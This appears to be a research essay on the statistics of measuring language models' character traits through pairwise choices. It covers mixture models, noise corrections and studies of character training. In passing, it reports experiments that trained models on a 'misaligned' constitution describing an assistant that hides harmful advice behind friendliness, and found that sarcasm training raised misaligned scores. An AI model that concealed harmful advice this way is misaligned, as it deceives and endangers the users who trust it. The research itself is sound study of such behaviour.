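### Whether a cycle among manners is a fault

The classic objection to circular preferences, that they can cost money, hardly applies to a model's manners. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less cash, but nobody loses anything when a model answers a coding question methodically and a grieving person gently.

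If a cycle comes from mixing different kinds of messages, it is a side effect of the model adapting its manner to each kind, as a good assistant should. A model that ranked its traits the same way for every message would have no such cycles, but it might respond to a grieving user in the same manner as to someone reporting a bug. A separate profile for each kind of message would describe the model better than a single ranking.

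A cycle within one kind of message is more of a concern. If the attribute rule governed replies to grieving users, they would get a practical, supportive or direct answer depending on which two traits the prompt offered. The harm is probably small, because ordinary system prompts don't offer a choice between two traits. But none of the three could count as the model's favorite trait for such messages, so a profile should list them together without ranking them against each other.

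## Detecting several orderings behind one ranking

Suppose a language model ranks three traits as "methodical", "gentle", "playful" in half of its trials and in the reverse order in the other half. Each trait then wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so all three are rated 1000. A model that picks at random gets the same ratings.

No test for cycles can distinguish these two models. All the log-odds are zero for both, so the triangle test finds no cycles and the Bradley-Terry predictions match the results. The difference still matters if something in the conversation determines which order applies. The first model might be reliably methodical with programmers and reliably playful with people planning a party, while the second would not reliably favor either trait with either group.

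If one order applies more often than the other, the two cancel only partly. For example, if the first order applies in 70% of trials, "methodical" beats each of the other two traits 70% of the time, and "gentle" beats "playful" 70% of the time. A model that has only the first order but errs in 30% of its choices would produce the same percentages.

### A mixture of Bradley-Terry models

Chawla and colleagues, who found that seven open-weight models broke strong stochastic transitivity more often than chance allows, propose that each model switches between several consistent orderings. In their mixture model, every choice has up to three steps:

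1. Draw one of the orderings at random. Ordering k has weight q_k, and the weights add up to 1.
2. With probability g_k, ignore the ordering and flip a coin.
3. Otherwise, choose between the two items with Bradley-Terry probabilities, using the strengths that belong to ordering k.

The probability that item i wins is therefore

P(i over j) = Σ_k q_k × [g_k/2 + (1 − g_k) / (1 + e^(−(s_ik − s_jk)))]

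where s_ik is the strength of item i in ordering k. The coin flip is there because language models often refuse to choose in hard cases, or state that they are picking at random.

Suppose a model uses two orderings, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The first puts "methodical" two units of log-odds above "playful", the second puts it two units below, and the model picks at random in 10% of choices. "Methodical" then wins 84% of the time under the first ordering and 16% under the second, or 64% overall. A plain Bradley-Terry fit to this pair would give a gap of about 100 Elo points, although the gap is about 350 points in each ordering.

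The fit allows up to five orderings, with a prior that favors a small number. Chawla and colleagues report the effective number of orderings, e^(−Σ q_k ln q_k), where q_k is the weight of ordering k. Two equally weighted orderings give 2, and weights of 90% and 10% give 1.4.

Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to the choices from the transitivity test and to people's answers from the Moral Machine experiment. In the transitivity test, the models saw all 1,225 pairs of each task's 50 items in both orders and in four wordings, and answered each version several times. Two of the four wordings for the jokes described the model as a professional comedian.

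### How many orderings the fits found

The table gives the effective number of orderings. An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly, so its number is less reliable.

| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
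| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering on the moral dilemmas, in which it spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. It had about three orderings on jokes.

People's answers to the dilemmas split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's (rank correlation 0.68). The second, with 26%, spared doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law at the expense of children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, was unrelated to Gemma 4's ordering. These percentages are shares of comparisons, not people, because the fit doesn't use who gave which answer.

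To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues used cross-validation, leaving out a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases the mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with or without guessing. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

The gain was small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the fits for those tasks being close to a single ordering, but this contradicts the table, where five of the seven models had at least two orderings for jokes and four did for cities. Extra orderings that don't improve predictions have weak support, so Gemma 4's three orderings for jokes are much less certain than the gains on moral dilemmas might suggest.

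Two models can have similar overall rankings even when the separate orderings behind those rankings differ. On the moral dilemmas, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings, but some of their separate orderings disagreed. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B also agreed overall, although some of their orderings had little in common. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had different overall rankings, even though some of their orderings matched.

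Two of these three examples are uncertain. Qwen 2.5's fit on the dilemmas converged poorly. DeepSeek has about five orderings and GPT-OSS about four, so there are about twenty pairs to compare, and a few could match moderately well by chance.

### Confusion, wording and noise

Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament whose members hold different values. City populations are a useful test of this idea because values should not affect the answer to a factual question. DeepSeek-R1 14B still had about three orderings of the cities. Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, was 41st in the ordering with the most weight and third in two others, nearly level with New York. Louisville's position varied in a similar way for Qwen 2.5. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items, and they use the parliament comparison only for tasks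 that involve values.

The fit alone can't show whether a model has two characters or just interprets a few trait words inconsistently. If a model sometimes reads "critical" as analytical and sometimes as fault-finding, a trait study could find one ordering with "critical" near the top and another with it near the bottom. A simple check is to remove the few traits that move most between the orderings. If the remaining traits keep the same order in every ordering, the differences probably come from how the model interprets those few words, not from two characters.

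Differences in prompt wording could also produce several orderings. The fit uses only how many times each item beat each other item, added up over all wordings and both presentation orders. If a model ranked jokes one way when told to act as a comedian and another way when given no role, the fit would produce two orderings. Chawla and colleagues separated the wordings and presentation orders for their transitivity test but not for the mixture. Fitting the mixture separately to each combination of wording and presentation order would show whether several orderings remain.

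A mixture also can't explain all the violations of strong transitivity. Eight of the 28 model fits gave a single ordering, which can't produce violations under Bradley-Terry, yet in all eight cases the choices violated the rule more than chance would explain. OLMo 3 had one ordering for half-lives and a median excess of 0.077, almost the same as DeepSeek on the moral dilemmas, where the fit gave nearly five orderings. Something other than a mixture must have caused OLMo's violations, unless the fit missed some orderings.

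Chawla and colleagues tested for such misses by simulating data from known mixtures. The fit recovered one, two or three orderings well. With five, it generally got the order of the items right but not their exact strengths, and it underestimated how often the model guessed. It did worst when there were many similar orderings or when most choices were guesses. The numbers near 5 in the table are also doubtful because the fit allowed at most five orderings.

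Correlated noise can also look like a mixture, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the appeal of each trait varies from trial to trial, and "methodical" and "structured" rise and fall together because both suit the same requests. In Thurstone's model, suppose "methodical", "structured" and "playful" have average appeals of 1, 0.5 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. If "methodical" and "structured" have a correlation of 0.9 and "playful" varies independently, "methodical" beats "structured" 87% of the time but beats "playful" only 76% of the time. This violates strong transitivity even though the average appeals form a single order.

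There is no sharp line between noise and several orderings. Whenever appeals vary at random, the values drawn in a given trial put the traits in some order, so even Thurstone's model is a mixture of orderings. Chawla and colleagues further claim that the orderings cluster around a few distinct ones.

The percentages may also fit a model with no orderings. Huang and colleagues give each item a rating and a cyclic part, which in the simplest case is a position on a circle. The log-odds between two items is the difference in their ratings plus a constant times the sine of the angle between them. If three equally rated traits sit 120 degrees apart and the constant is 0.8, each beats the next two-thirds of the time. Three equally weighted orderings, each starting with a different trait and going around the circle in the same direction, give the same percentages. Chawla and colleagues compared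 the mixture only with single-ordering Bradley-Terry models, so its better predictions show that one strength per item is not enough, but not that the additional structure consists of orderings.

### Whether any mixture fits

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether any mixture of orderings could produce a model's choices, without assuming Bradley-Terry probabilities or a maximum number of orderings. They gave five models pairs of short scenarios and asked which was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. They used six sets of scenarios that differed in severity and presented each set in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models.

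The percentages come from the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first word, not from sampled answers, so they contain no sampling error.

Only 13 of the 60 sets fit any mixture of orderings. In 36 sets, a single ordering predicted the more probable answer to every pair, but in only eight of those did that answer have at least 90% probability for every pair. A set can fit one ordering in this loose sense and still break the triangle inequality, in which case no mixture fits it. This happens if a model always chooses A over B and B over C but chooses A over C only half the time.

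The results changed when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its twelve sets. Four of the five models then fit both a single ordering and a mixture, and their rankings of the principles were nearly identical. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on the averages after failing it on all twelve separate sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from separate sets.

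Averaging tends to pull percentages toward 50%, which makes the mixture test easier to pass, since a model that flips a coin for every pair always passes. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) saw a similar effect in 20 models choosing between gambles (*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*). Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 moved the probabilities closer to 50%, and the average number of passes rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. So a pass is weak evidence of consistent orderings, especially when the data combine many prompts, as in the study by Chawla and colleagues.

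Position bias may have caused some of the failures, since each of the 60 sets used only one presentation order. Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to reduce that bias, but averaging over different scenarios can hide real differences. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so we can't tell from their results which one made the averages look so orderly. They also ran all five models without reasoning, and a model that reasons before answering might choose more consistently.

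### What pairwise percentages leave open

When every trial is a separate choice between two traits, the only information about the orderings is the percentage of trials each trait wins in each pair. Any two explanations that predict the same percentages will fit equally well, however many trials the researcher adds.

The even split at the start of this section is one such case, as are unequal splits between opposed orderings. If a model follows one ordering with weight q and its exact reverse the rest of the time, the formula gives the same percentages as a single ordering with an additional guessing rate of 2(1 − q). A 70–30 split looks just like one ordering with 60% guessing, and a 50–50 split like pure guessing. Since the fit favors few orderings, it will tend to produce one ordering with guessing. A study that finds one ordering should therefore publish the guessing rate, because a high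 rate could come from a large minority of choices that follow the reverse ordering.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that with at least five items, the exact percentage of choices each item wins against each other item is enough to determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry orderings, except in special cases. Counting the unknowns suggests why four items aren't enough. Four items give six percentages for seven unknowns (three free strengths per ordering and one mixing weight), while five give ten percentages for nine unknowns.

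Statisticians call this generic identifiability, and Fang and colleagues contrast it with strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. A randomly drawn mixture would almost never be an exception. But mixtures of opposed orderings are among the exceptions, and a language model could plausibly have two opposite manners.

Two orderings that are nearly, but not exactly, opposed can be recovered in principle, but this takes many comparisons. Suppose two orderings have equal weight, and one puts "methodical" 2 units of log-odds above "playful" while the other puts it 1.8 units below. "Methodical" then wins 51.1% of the time, and a researcher would need about 15,000 comparisons of that pair to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. The theorem also assumes exactly two orderings and an exact Bradley-Terry curve within each, and real choices satisfy neither condition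 precisely.

According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), even a mixed population's average reward, the counterpart of average strength here, can't be learned from comparisons that don't identify who made them. If "methodical" leads "playful" by 869 points in one ordering and trails by 174 in another, and the two orderings have equal weight, it wins 63% of the time with an average lead of 347 points. Leads of 174 and 22 points also produce a 63% win rate, but their average is only 98. A rating based on mixed choices is therefore not the average of the ratings in the separate orderings.

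In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly which explanations fit the percentage for one pair when each answer comes from an unknown source. An even split could come from sources that all answer at random, from two camps that never change their minds, or from sources that have no preference but must pick something. If one trait wins 70% of the time, perhaps 70% of the sources always choose it, or perhaps 40% always choose it and the other 60% have no preference and pick at random. They prove that no test based on such answers can reliably tell these explanations apart.

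Measuring both indifference and lasting disagreement requires two additions to two-way choices. Letting sources decline to choose shows how often they are indifferent, and asking the same source twice shows whether sources fall into camps with lasting differences in preference. The work that identifies these additions uses people who label data as its sources, so a study of a single language model has to decide what to treat as a source. This could be the user's message, the conversation so far, or the wording of the prompt.

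### Offering three traits at once

A three-way choice can distinguish opposed orderings from indifference without linking any trials. Suppose a model follows the ordering "methodical", "gentle", "playful" half the time and the reverse the other half. Offered all three, it picks "methodical" half the time, "playful" half the time and "gentle" never. An indifferent model picks each a third of the time, and the probability that it never picks "gentle" in twelve trials is under 1%. A small experiment could therefore tell the two cases apart, which even millions of pairwise trials can't do. Errors by the judge would give "gentle" a few wins, so a real study would need somewhat more than twelve trials.

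*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar idea for training language models on human feedback, where pairwise labels can fail to separate groups of people with different preferences, and richer choices, such as three-way ones, may help. In a three-way version of the trait test, the prompt would list three traits in random order, and the judge would have to tell all three apart.

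### Linking several choices

The other approach is to record which choices belong together. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, illustrates its value with two imaginary people who each make the same three choices in 100 separate rounds:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a consistent order | 100 | 0 |
| Rounds with a cycle | 0 | 100 |
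| A chosen over B | 66% | 66% |
| B chosen over C | 67% | 66% |
| C chosen over A | 67% | 66% |

The first person uses three different orders about equally often. The second goes around the circle one way in 66 rounds and the other way in 34. The percentages alone don't show that the first person is consistent in every round and the second in none, but the complete rounds do.

Linked rounds also solve the opening problem of distinguishing a model that has two opposed orderings from an indifferent one. Suppose a model keeps to one of the two orderings throughout each round, and 10% of its recorded choices are wrong. All three choices in a round will then match one of the orderings 73% of the time, compared with 25% for an indifferent model. Twenty rounds would almost always be enough to tell the two models apart.

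Asking each question twice per round also makes it possible to estimate the errors. *The Individual True and Error Model* describes this design for three items, where six answers give 64 possible patterns per round. The analysis assumes that preferences stay fixed within a round and only the errors vary.

Putting a language model's choices in one conversation links them, but it also lets the model see its earlier answers, which can change the later ones. When Song and colleagues gave twelve models a record of their ten most recent choices between gambles, the average number of passes on the mixture test fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30. The sequence of questions also had a large effect. Across ten random sequences, the number of tests Llama 2 13B passed ranged from 0 to all 30.

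Researchers can avoid this by copying the conversation, which is impossible with human participants. They start several copies from the same opening messages and offer a different pair of traits in each, so no copy contains the model's choices from the others. If something in the opening messages determines the ordering, the choices across copies will be consistent with one ordering. If the model draws a new ordering at random for every reply, as the formula literally describes, the choices will be independent and linking them will reveal nothing, though the three-way choice would still work.

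### What a trait version would need

Chawla and colleagues didn't test traits. The trait test adds two complications: the user's message, which may influence the ordering, and the judge's errors.

The data file has to record the message and each trait's wording and position, as well as the winner. A researcher can then let the weights of the orderings depend on the message. For example, one ordering might have a weight of 90% for coding questions and 20% for personal ones. If the file contains only winners and losers, the fit has to treat the choice of ordering as random.

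Most existing trait data are too thin for this, so a new study with about 30 traits is more practical. Two orderings of 30 traits have 61 unknowns, including the weight and two guessing rates, and the 435 pairs provide plenty of percentages to estimate them from. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Compare every pair in both positions, with a new message each time, and fit one, two and three orderings with a position term. Compare their predictions for pairs left out of the fit, and include a model with a cyclic part in the comparison.
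2. Simulate data of the same size from the single-ordering fit, with the estimated position bias and judge errors. If the mixture fit often finds two orderings in these data, finding two in the real data means little.
3. Choose 100 messages of varied kinds and ten pairs of traits. Run every pair four times on every message, twice in each position, for a total of 4,000 trials.
4. For each pair, compare how often two runs disagree on the same message and on different messages, keeping the positions the same.
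5. Offer "no preference" in an additional set of trials, to measure indifference directly.

The fourth step treats each message as a source and repeats the comparison on it. Suppose "methodical" and "playful" each win half their comparisons because the winner depends on the message, and the judge errs in 10% of replies. Two runs will disagree 50% of the time on different messages but only 18% of the time on the same message. If the model is indifferent between the two traits, both figures will be 50%.

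Agreement on a message can also come from the model's habits or from mistakes that the judge repeats. Running the same messages with the instruction to choose "randomly" gives a baseline for the habits, and human labels on some of the replies can reveal the mistakes.

Chawla and colleagues note that they have no evidence for their orderings beyond the choices, and suggest looking for the orderings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. A simpler check is to use the repeated messages. A researcher can use five of the ten pairs to estimate which ordering applies to each message, then predict the winners of the other five. If the orderings are real and depend on the message, these predictions should be more accurate than those from a single ranking.

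## Comparing profiles between models and before and after training

Maiya and colleagues used trait profiles to find out what character training changed in a model, and Krishna and colleagues used them to see how similar models from different developers are. Neither team reported intervals, so readers have to work out which differences could be noise.

### What character training changed

Maiya and colleagues trained three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on 11 constitutions. Most described a style, such as "poetic", "sarcastic" or "nonchalant". Three were about values: "loving", "flourishing" (an assistant that puts the good of humanity first) and "misaligned" (an assistant that hides harmful advice behind a friendly manner).

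Training began with distillation. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. The small model was then trained to write more like GLM and less like its own earlier answers. In the next stage, introspection, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those.

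Before training, the three models had different profiles. Qwen favored "methodical" and "formal", Llama leaned toward "colloquial", and Gemma favored "excitable", "enthusiastic" and even "anxious". The average rank correlation between the three rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution, and all three models' ratings were more spread out. Lambert writes that Qwen's personality was harder to edit out than Llama's or Gemma's.

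Training on the "loving" and "flourishing" constitutions lowered the ratings of traits like "arrogant". The "loving" models became more gentle and contemplative, while the "flourishing" models became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic. Training on the "misaligned" constitution had the opposite effect, making models more argumentative and less remorseful.

Maiya and colleagues stress that opposing traits fell even though the constitutions describe only desired behavior. They conclude that the models learned the constitution's intent and not just its wording. The training method supports this conclusion, because distillation taught the small model to avoid its own ordinary answers. Those answers were rarely arrogant or cruel, so the training hardly ever penalized arrogance directly.

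The constitutions do mention some unwanted behavior, though. One statement in the "loving" constitution includes "avoiding harshness or judgment", so a fall in "blunt" or "critical" would not show that the model had generalized. Some traits also have to fall because the average rating is fixed. If ten traits gain 200 points each, the other 134 must lose about 15 points on average, so only a much larger fall is evidence that training suppressed a particular trait.

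### Nine models from nine developers

In early 2026, Krishna and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B and Trinity Mini. They usually chose a smaller version to save money and assumed, but did not test, that larger models in the same family would have similar profiles.

The nine models form 36 pairs, whose rank correlations averaged 0.763. The lowest was 0.636, between Qwen and Trinity, and the highest was 0.906, between Claude and GPT-5.1. Krishna and colleagues conclude that developers have converged on a systematic, methodical and analytical assistant.

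A fairly high correlation can coexist with a lot of disagreement. If two models agreed on the top ten and bottom ten traits but ordered the other 124 at random, their rank correlation would still be about 0.36. Krishna and colleagues therefore also measured how much each trait's rank varied across the nine models:

| Position by average rank | Average standard deviation of a trait's rank |
|---|---|
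| Top 20 | 9.2 places |
| 21 to 50 | 18.5 places |
| 51 to 100 | 22.5 places |
| Below 100 | 15.7 places |

Among the listed traits, "poetic" varied most in rank between models, with a standard deviation of 36.8 places. Random rankings would have given about 42, so the models hardly agree on where it belongs. "Contemplative" (34.9), "simplistic" (34.4) and "playful" (31.1) varied nearly as much. Sampling error alone would produce much smaller differences.

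Models agree more about the traits at the top and bottom of the table than about those in the middle, partly because the table orders traits by average rank. A trait can have an average rank of 5 only if nearly every model puts it close to the top. If half the models put a trait near the top and half near the bottom, its average falls in the middle.

Krishna and colleagues also note that models agree more on the top 20 traits (average standard deviation 9.2) than on the bottom 45 (15.7). They take this as support for earlier research suggesting that alignment training amplifies traits better than it suppresses them. But the gap nearly disappears when the groups are similar in size (the top 50 traits average 14.8), so these figures give little support to that conclusion.

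Models can have a similar manner and still differ in values. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted Bradley-Terry models to replies to 43,960 questions, each of which gave a model the chance to express two of 3,302 values. Claude's and Grok's value rankings were negatively correlated. Each value appeared in only about 27 questions on average, so the ratings must be very noisy. But noise pulls correlations toward zero, so a clearly negative one probably reflects a real difference.

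All nine trait profiles came from one judge, GLM 4.5 Air. If it tends to label any orderly reply "structured", that trait will rise in every profile and the models will look more alike than they are. Krishna and colleagues left GLM chat models out of the test because judges tend to favor their own output. In the study by Maiya and colleagues, GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the replies that the small models were trained to imitate and judged the results. Some of the convergence after training may therefore come from the judge recognizing its own style of loving reply. Repeating the judgments with an unrelated model would test this without any new training.

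### How noise lowers a correlation

Sampling error disturbs each ranking separately, so it makes two profiles look less alike. The size of the effect depends on each profile's reliability R, the share of the variance in its ratings that is real:

R = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Suppose a model's true ratings have a standard deviation of 60 points and a standard error of 29, as with 10,256 comparisons. R is then 3,600/(3,600 + 841), or 0.81. The estimated ratings of two models with identical preferences would have a correlation of only about 0.81, and their rank correlation would be slightly lower. The table gives this ceiling for other cases. Its last column is for ratings from a single pass of Elo updates at K = 32, which have a standard error of about 53 points.

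| True spread (standard deviation) | Error 19 (25,000 comparisons) | Error 29 (10,256 comparisons) | Error 53 (one Elo pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 60 points | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 100 points | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 200 points | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Training that strengthened a model's preferences without changing their order would raise the ceiling and could raise the correlation between models. This could explain part of the rise from 0.44 to 0.87.

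Noise could explain the whole rise only if the untrained profiles were at least half noise. In that case, the untrained ratings would have an observed standard deviation of at most about 27 points if they came from a single fit to 25,000 comparisons, or about 75 if they came from one Elo pass at K = 32. Maiya and colleagues plot the ratings in histograms, so readers can compare the untrained spread with these limits. Gemma's top-rated traits also count against pure noise, since chance would be unlikely to put closely related traits such as "excitable" and "enthusiastic" near the top together.

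The convergence is probably real, but its size depends on how Maiya and colleagues computed the ratings. Suppose the true spread was 60 points before training and 200 after. With a single fit, correcting for noise changes the correlation from 0.44 to 0.48 before training and from 0.87 to 0.88 after, so the rise barely changes. With one Elo pass, the corrected correlations are 0.78 before and 0.93 after, and most of the rise disappears.

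Sampling error lowers the correlations between the nine models' profiles, so it can't have created the agreement between them. If each profile had a true spread of 100 points, correcting for this error would raise the average correlation from 0.763 to 0.83. A biased judge, however, could have created the agreement.

A researcher can also estimate reliability directly from the data by splitting one model's comparisons into two random halves, fitting each half separately, and correlating the two sets of ratings. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full profile is about 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.70 between halves means a reliability of 0.82. Krishna and colleagues published all 102,560 responses they collected, so anyone can make this correction to their results.

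### How large a change has to be

A change in a rating contains the errors of both profiles, so its standard error is √2 times that of one rating. That is 26 points with 25,000 comparisons per profile and 41 points with 10,256. Testing many traits at once raises the bar further:

| Traits tested | Critical value | Change needed, 25,000 comparisons each | Change needed, 10,256 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
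| One, named in advance | 1.96 | 52 points | 81 points |
| Ten, named in advance | 2.81 | 74 points | 116 points |
| All 144 | 3.58 | 94 points | 147 points |

These figures assume a single fit and mostly even matches, so they are minimums.

Maiya and colleagues display the five traits that rose most and the five that fell most after each training run. Selecting the most extreme of 144 traits produces large changes even by chance. If training had changed nothing, the largest rise would still be about 69 points, and the top five would average about 57. A displayed change below 94 points is therefore weak evidence that training affected the trait, unless there was a reason to expect that change beforehand.

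The same problem affects the most striking result in the study by Krishna and colleagues, a comparison of GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o. They think it highly likely that the two share a base model, which would mean that later training caused the differences. The overall rank correlation was 0.831, but some traits moved a long way:

| Trait | Change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|
| Poetic | 29th to 124th |
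| Patient | 79th to 17th |
| Idealistic | down 62 places |
| Conservative | up 61 places |
| Nostalgic | down 52 places |
| Enthusiastic | down 47 places |
| Mystical | 111th to 136th |
| Structured | 9th to 1st |

Whether a change in rank is significant depends on how closely the ratings are spaced. If 144 ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, a 29-point error moves a trait in the middle by about 8 places. If the standard deviation is 100 points, the same error moves it by about 17 places. Krishna and colleagues print each model's standard deviation beside its histogram.

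With a correction for testing 144 traits, a trait near the middle of the ranking has to move a long way between two profiles for the change to be statistically significant. The threshold is roughly 85 places if both profiles have a spread of 100 points, 60 places if the spread is 150, and 45 places if it is 200. "Poetic" fell 95 places, which is significant in all three cases. The changes in "patient", "idealistic" and "conservative" are significant only if the spread is at least about 150 points, and those in "nostalgic" and "enthusiastic" only if it is at least nearly 200.

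The published averages show that GPT-5.1's profile is fairly wide. Its 17 creative traits average 757, 243 points below neutral. Even if every creative trait had that rating and all the other traits were equal, the standard deviation would be 89 points, so the real figure must be higher. GPT-4o's spread matters just as much, because its middle ranks are less certain if its profile was much flatter.

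The two smallest shifts in the table need uncertainty intervals before anyone relies on them, because both could be due to chance. "Mystical" fell by only 25 places. "Structured" rose from ninth to first, but with a spread of 150 points, a trait near tenth place has a rank error of about five places.

Averages over groups of traits are much more precise. With 10,256 comparisons per profile, the change in the average rating of 17 traits has a standard error of only about 10 points, so a fall of 20 points would be significant if the researcher had chosen the group in advance. Most of the falling traits in the table belong to the same family, which suggests that GPT-5.1 became less expressive, even if the exact ranks are unreliable. Krishna and colleagues also cite OpenAI's tests, in which sycophantic responses fell from 14.5% to under 6%. This fits their description of a more restrained model,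 but the tests measured a different behavior.

GPT-5.1 appears to be less like GPT-4o (0.831) than like Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.906), but noise could also affect this comparison. If GPT-4o's true spread was 60 points and GPT-5.1's was 150, their observed correlation would be about 0.88 even if they ranked the traits in the same order. GPT-4o could then be as close to GPT-5.1 as Claude is.

### What a wider spread can mean

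Maiya and colleagues interpret the wider spread after training as stronger preferences, and call the trained assistants more "opinionated". But fewer judge errors would also widen the spread. Suppose a model prefers "gentle" to "formal" by 200 points both before and after training. If the judge names the wrong trait in 20% of replies before training, the recorded gap is 112 points. If training makes the model's manner more pronounced and the error rate falls to 5%, the recorded gap is 176 points. The recorded gap grows by more than 50%, although the preference is the same.

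A weaker position bias or a stronger habit would have a similar effect. For example, a model trained to be loving may write gently whichever trait it picks. The "randomly" wording can serve as a control for this too. If "gentle" rises just as much with that wording, training has probably changed the model's default manner rather than its choices. The difference may not matter to a developer who only wants a gentler assistant.

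A wider spread can also look like a change in particular traits. If "gentle" starts at 1100 and "arrogant" at 900, and all the model's preferences become twice as strong, the two traits move to 1200 and 800. On a chart of rating changes, training would then seem to have boosted "gentle" and suppressed "arrogant", even though the traits' order and relative distances are unchanged. To separate the two effects, a researcher can divide each profile's distances from 1000 by that profile's standard deviation, and then compare the results.

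This stretching can't explain all the changes that Maiya and colleagues found. Stretching one model's profile would move each trait in the same direction whatever the constitution. But "loving" and "misaligned" training moved traits in opposite directions, so the direction of change must depend on the constitution. That conclusion doesn't require uncertainty intervals, but claims about how much any single trait changed do.

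Differences in spread also complicate a claim about creativity. Krishna and colleagues compared the 17 creative traits with 15 assistant traits, such as "precise", "factual" and "disciplined". All nine models rated the assistant traits higher on average. Within one model, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of only about 10 points, so this result is likely to hold unless the judge favors orderly writing.

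They then found that the more creative models, including Grok, Qwen and Ministral, had narrower profiles (rank correlation 0.87), and suggested that these models have a more neutral identity. However, anything that flattens a profile brings every average closer to 1000. If GPT-5.1's ratings all moved halfway to 1000, its creative average would rise from 757 to about 879, and it would look much more creative even though the ranking of its traits hadn't changed. Some models may look creative only because they have a stronger position bias or replies that are harder to judge. Comparing the average rank of the creative traits would avoid this problem.

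### Another test of the same training

*Side Effects of Character Training*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested the Qwen version of Maiya and colleagues' training with EigenBench, in which models judge one another's replies against a written standard. Eleven models, each trained on one constitution, answered 200 moral dilemmas, and each was scored against all 11 constitutions. Unlike the trait studies, the paper published an error estimate for every score, calculated from 100 bootstrap rounds. These estimates are probably somewhat too small because the rounds resampled individual judgments rather than whole dilemmas.

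Training usually worked, with models gaining an average of 156 points over the untrained model on the constitution used to train them. The gains were largest for sycophancy (241), humor (226) and mathematical style (223). The gain for the "flourishing" constitution, which the paper calls "goodness", was only 15 points, possibly because Qwen was already trained to be helpful and harmless. These results support the main finding of the trait test with different judges and a different kind of task. According to the paper's appendix, though, the main results come from models that had finished only the distillation stage.

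The "loving" and "flourishing" constitutions had broadly similar effects on the trait profiles, but in EigenBench, training on either one lowered the model's score on the other. The results may differ because the "flourishing" constitution says that harsh truths are sometimes necessary, while the "loving" one avoids harshness. Both can lower "arrogant" and raise "supportive" but still conflict when a model has to tell someone something unpleasant.

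*Side Effects of Character Training* also found that the model trained on sarcasm scored 140 points above the untrained model on the "misaligned" constitution, compared with 115 for the model trained on that constitution. The 25-point difference is weak evidence that sarcasm training is worse, because the result stood out among 110 combinations. The 140-point rise is more worrying, because the training was not meant to make the model harmful. The link did not appear when the researchers put the sarcastic constitution in the prompt instead of training on it, so a developer can't use a prompted model to preview the side effects of training.

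### Running a before-and-after check

Small differences in procedure can look like differences in character. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* collected more than two million questionnaire responses from 25 open models and found that changing the order of the questions alone shifted personality scores considerably. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The trait test uses choices instead of questionnaires, but it is safest to assume that it has a similar weakness and to keep everything except the model constant.

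1. Before training, write down which traits should rise, which should fall and how large a change would matter. Include some traits that training should leave alone, so that side effects have a chance to show.
2. Draw one set of trials and run both versions of the model on it. Each trial should have the same pair of traits in the same order, the same user message, the same wording and the same temperature.
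3. Mix the replies from both versions and send them to the same version of the judge, without any sign of which model wrote them. If the judge's developer updates it between the two rounds, the old replies need new verdicts.
4. Have people label about 200 replies from each version. This shows whether the judge's error rate changed with training, though only a large change will be clear from a sample of that size.
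5. Fit both profiles with the same penalty and the same treatment of ties and refusals. Give each version its own position term, because training may change the bias, and report how many trials had no winner in each.
6. Bootstrap the changes by resampling trials and including both versions' results for every trial drawn. If many trials share a message, resample whole messages.
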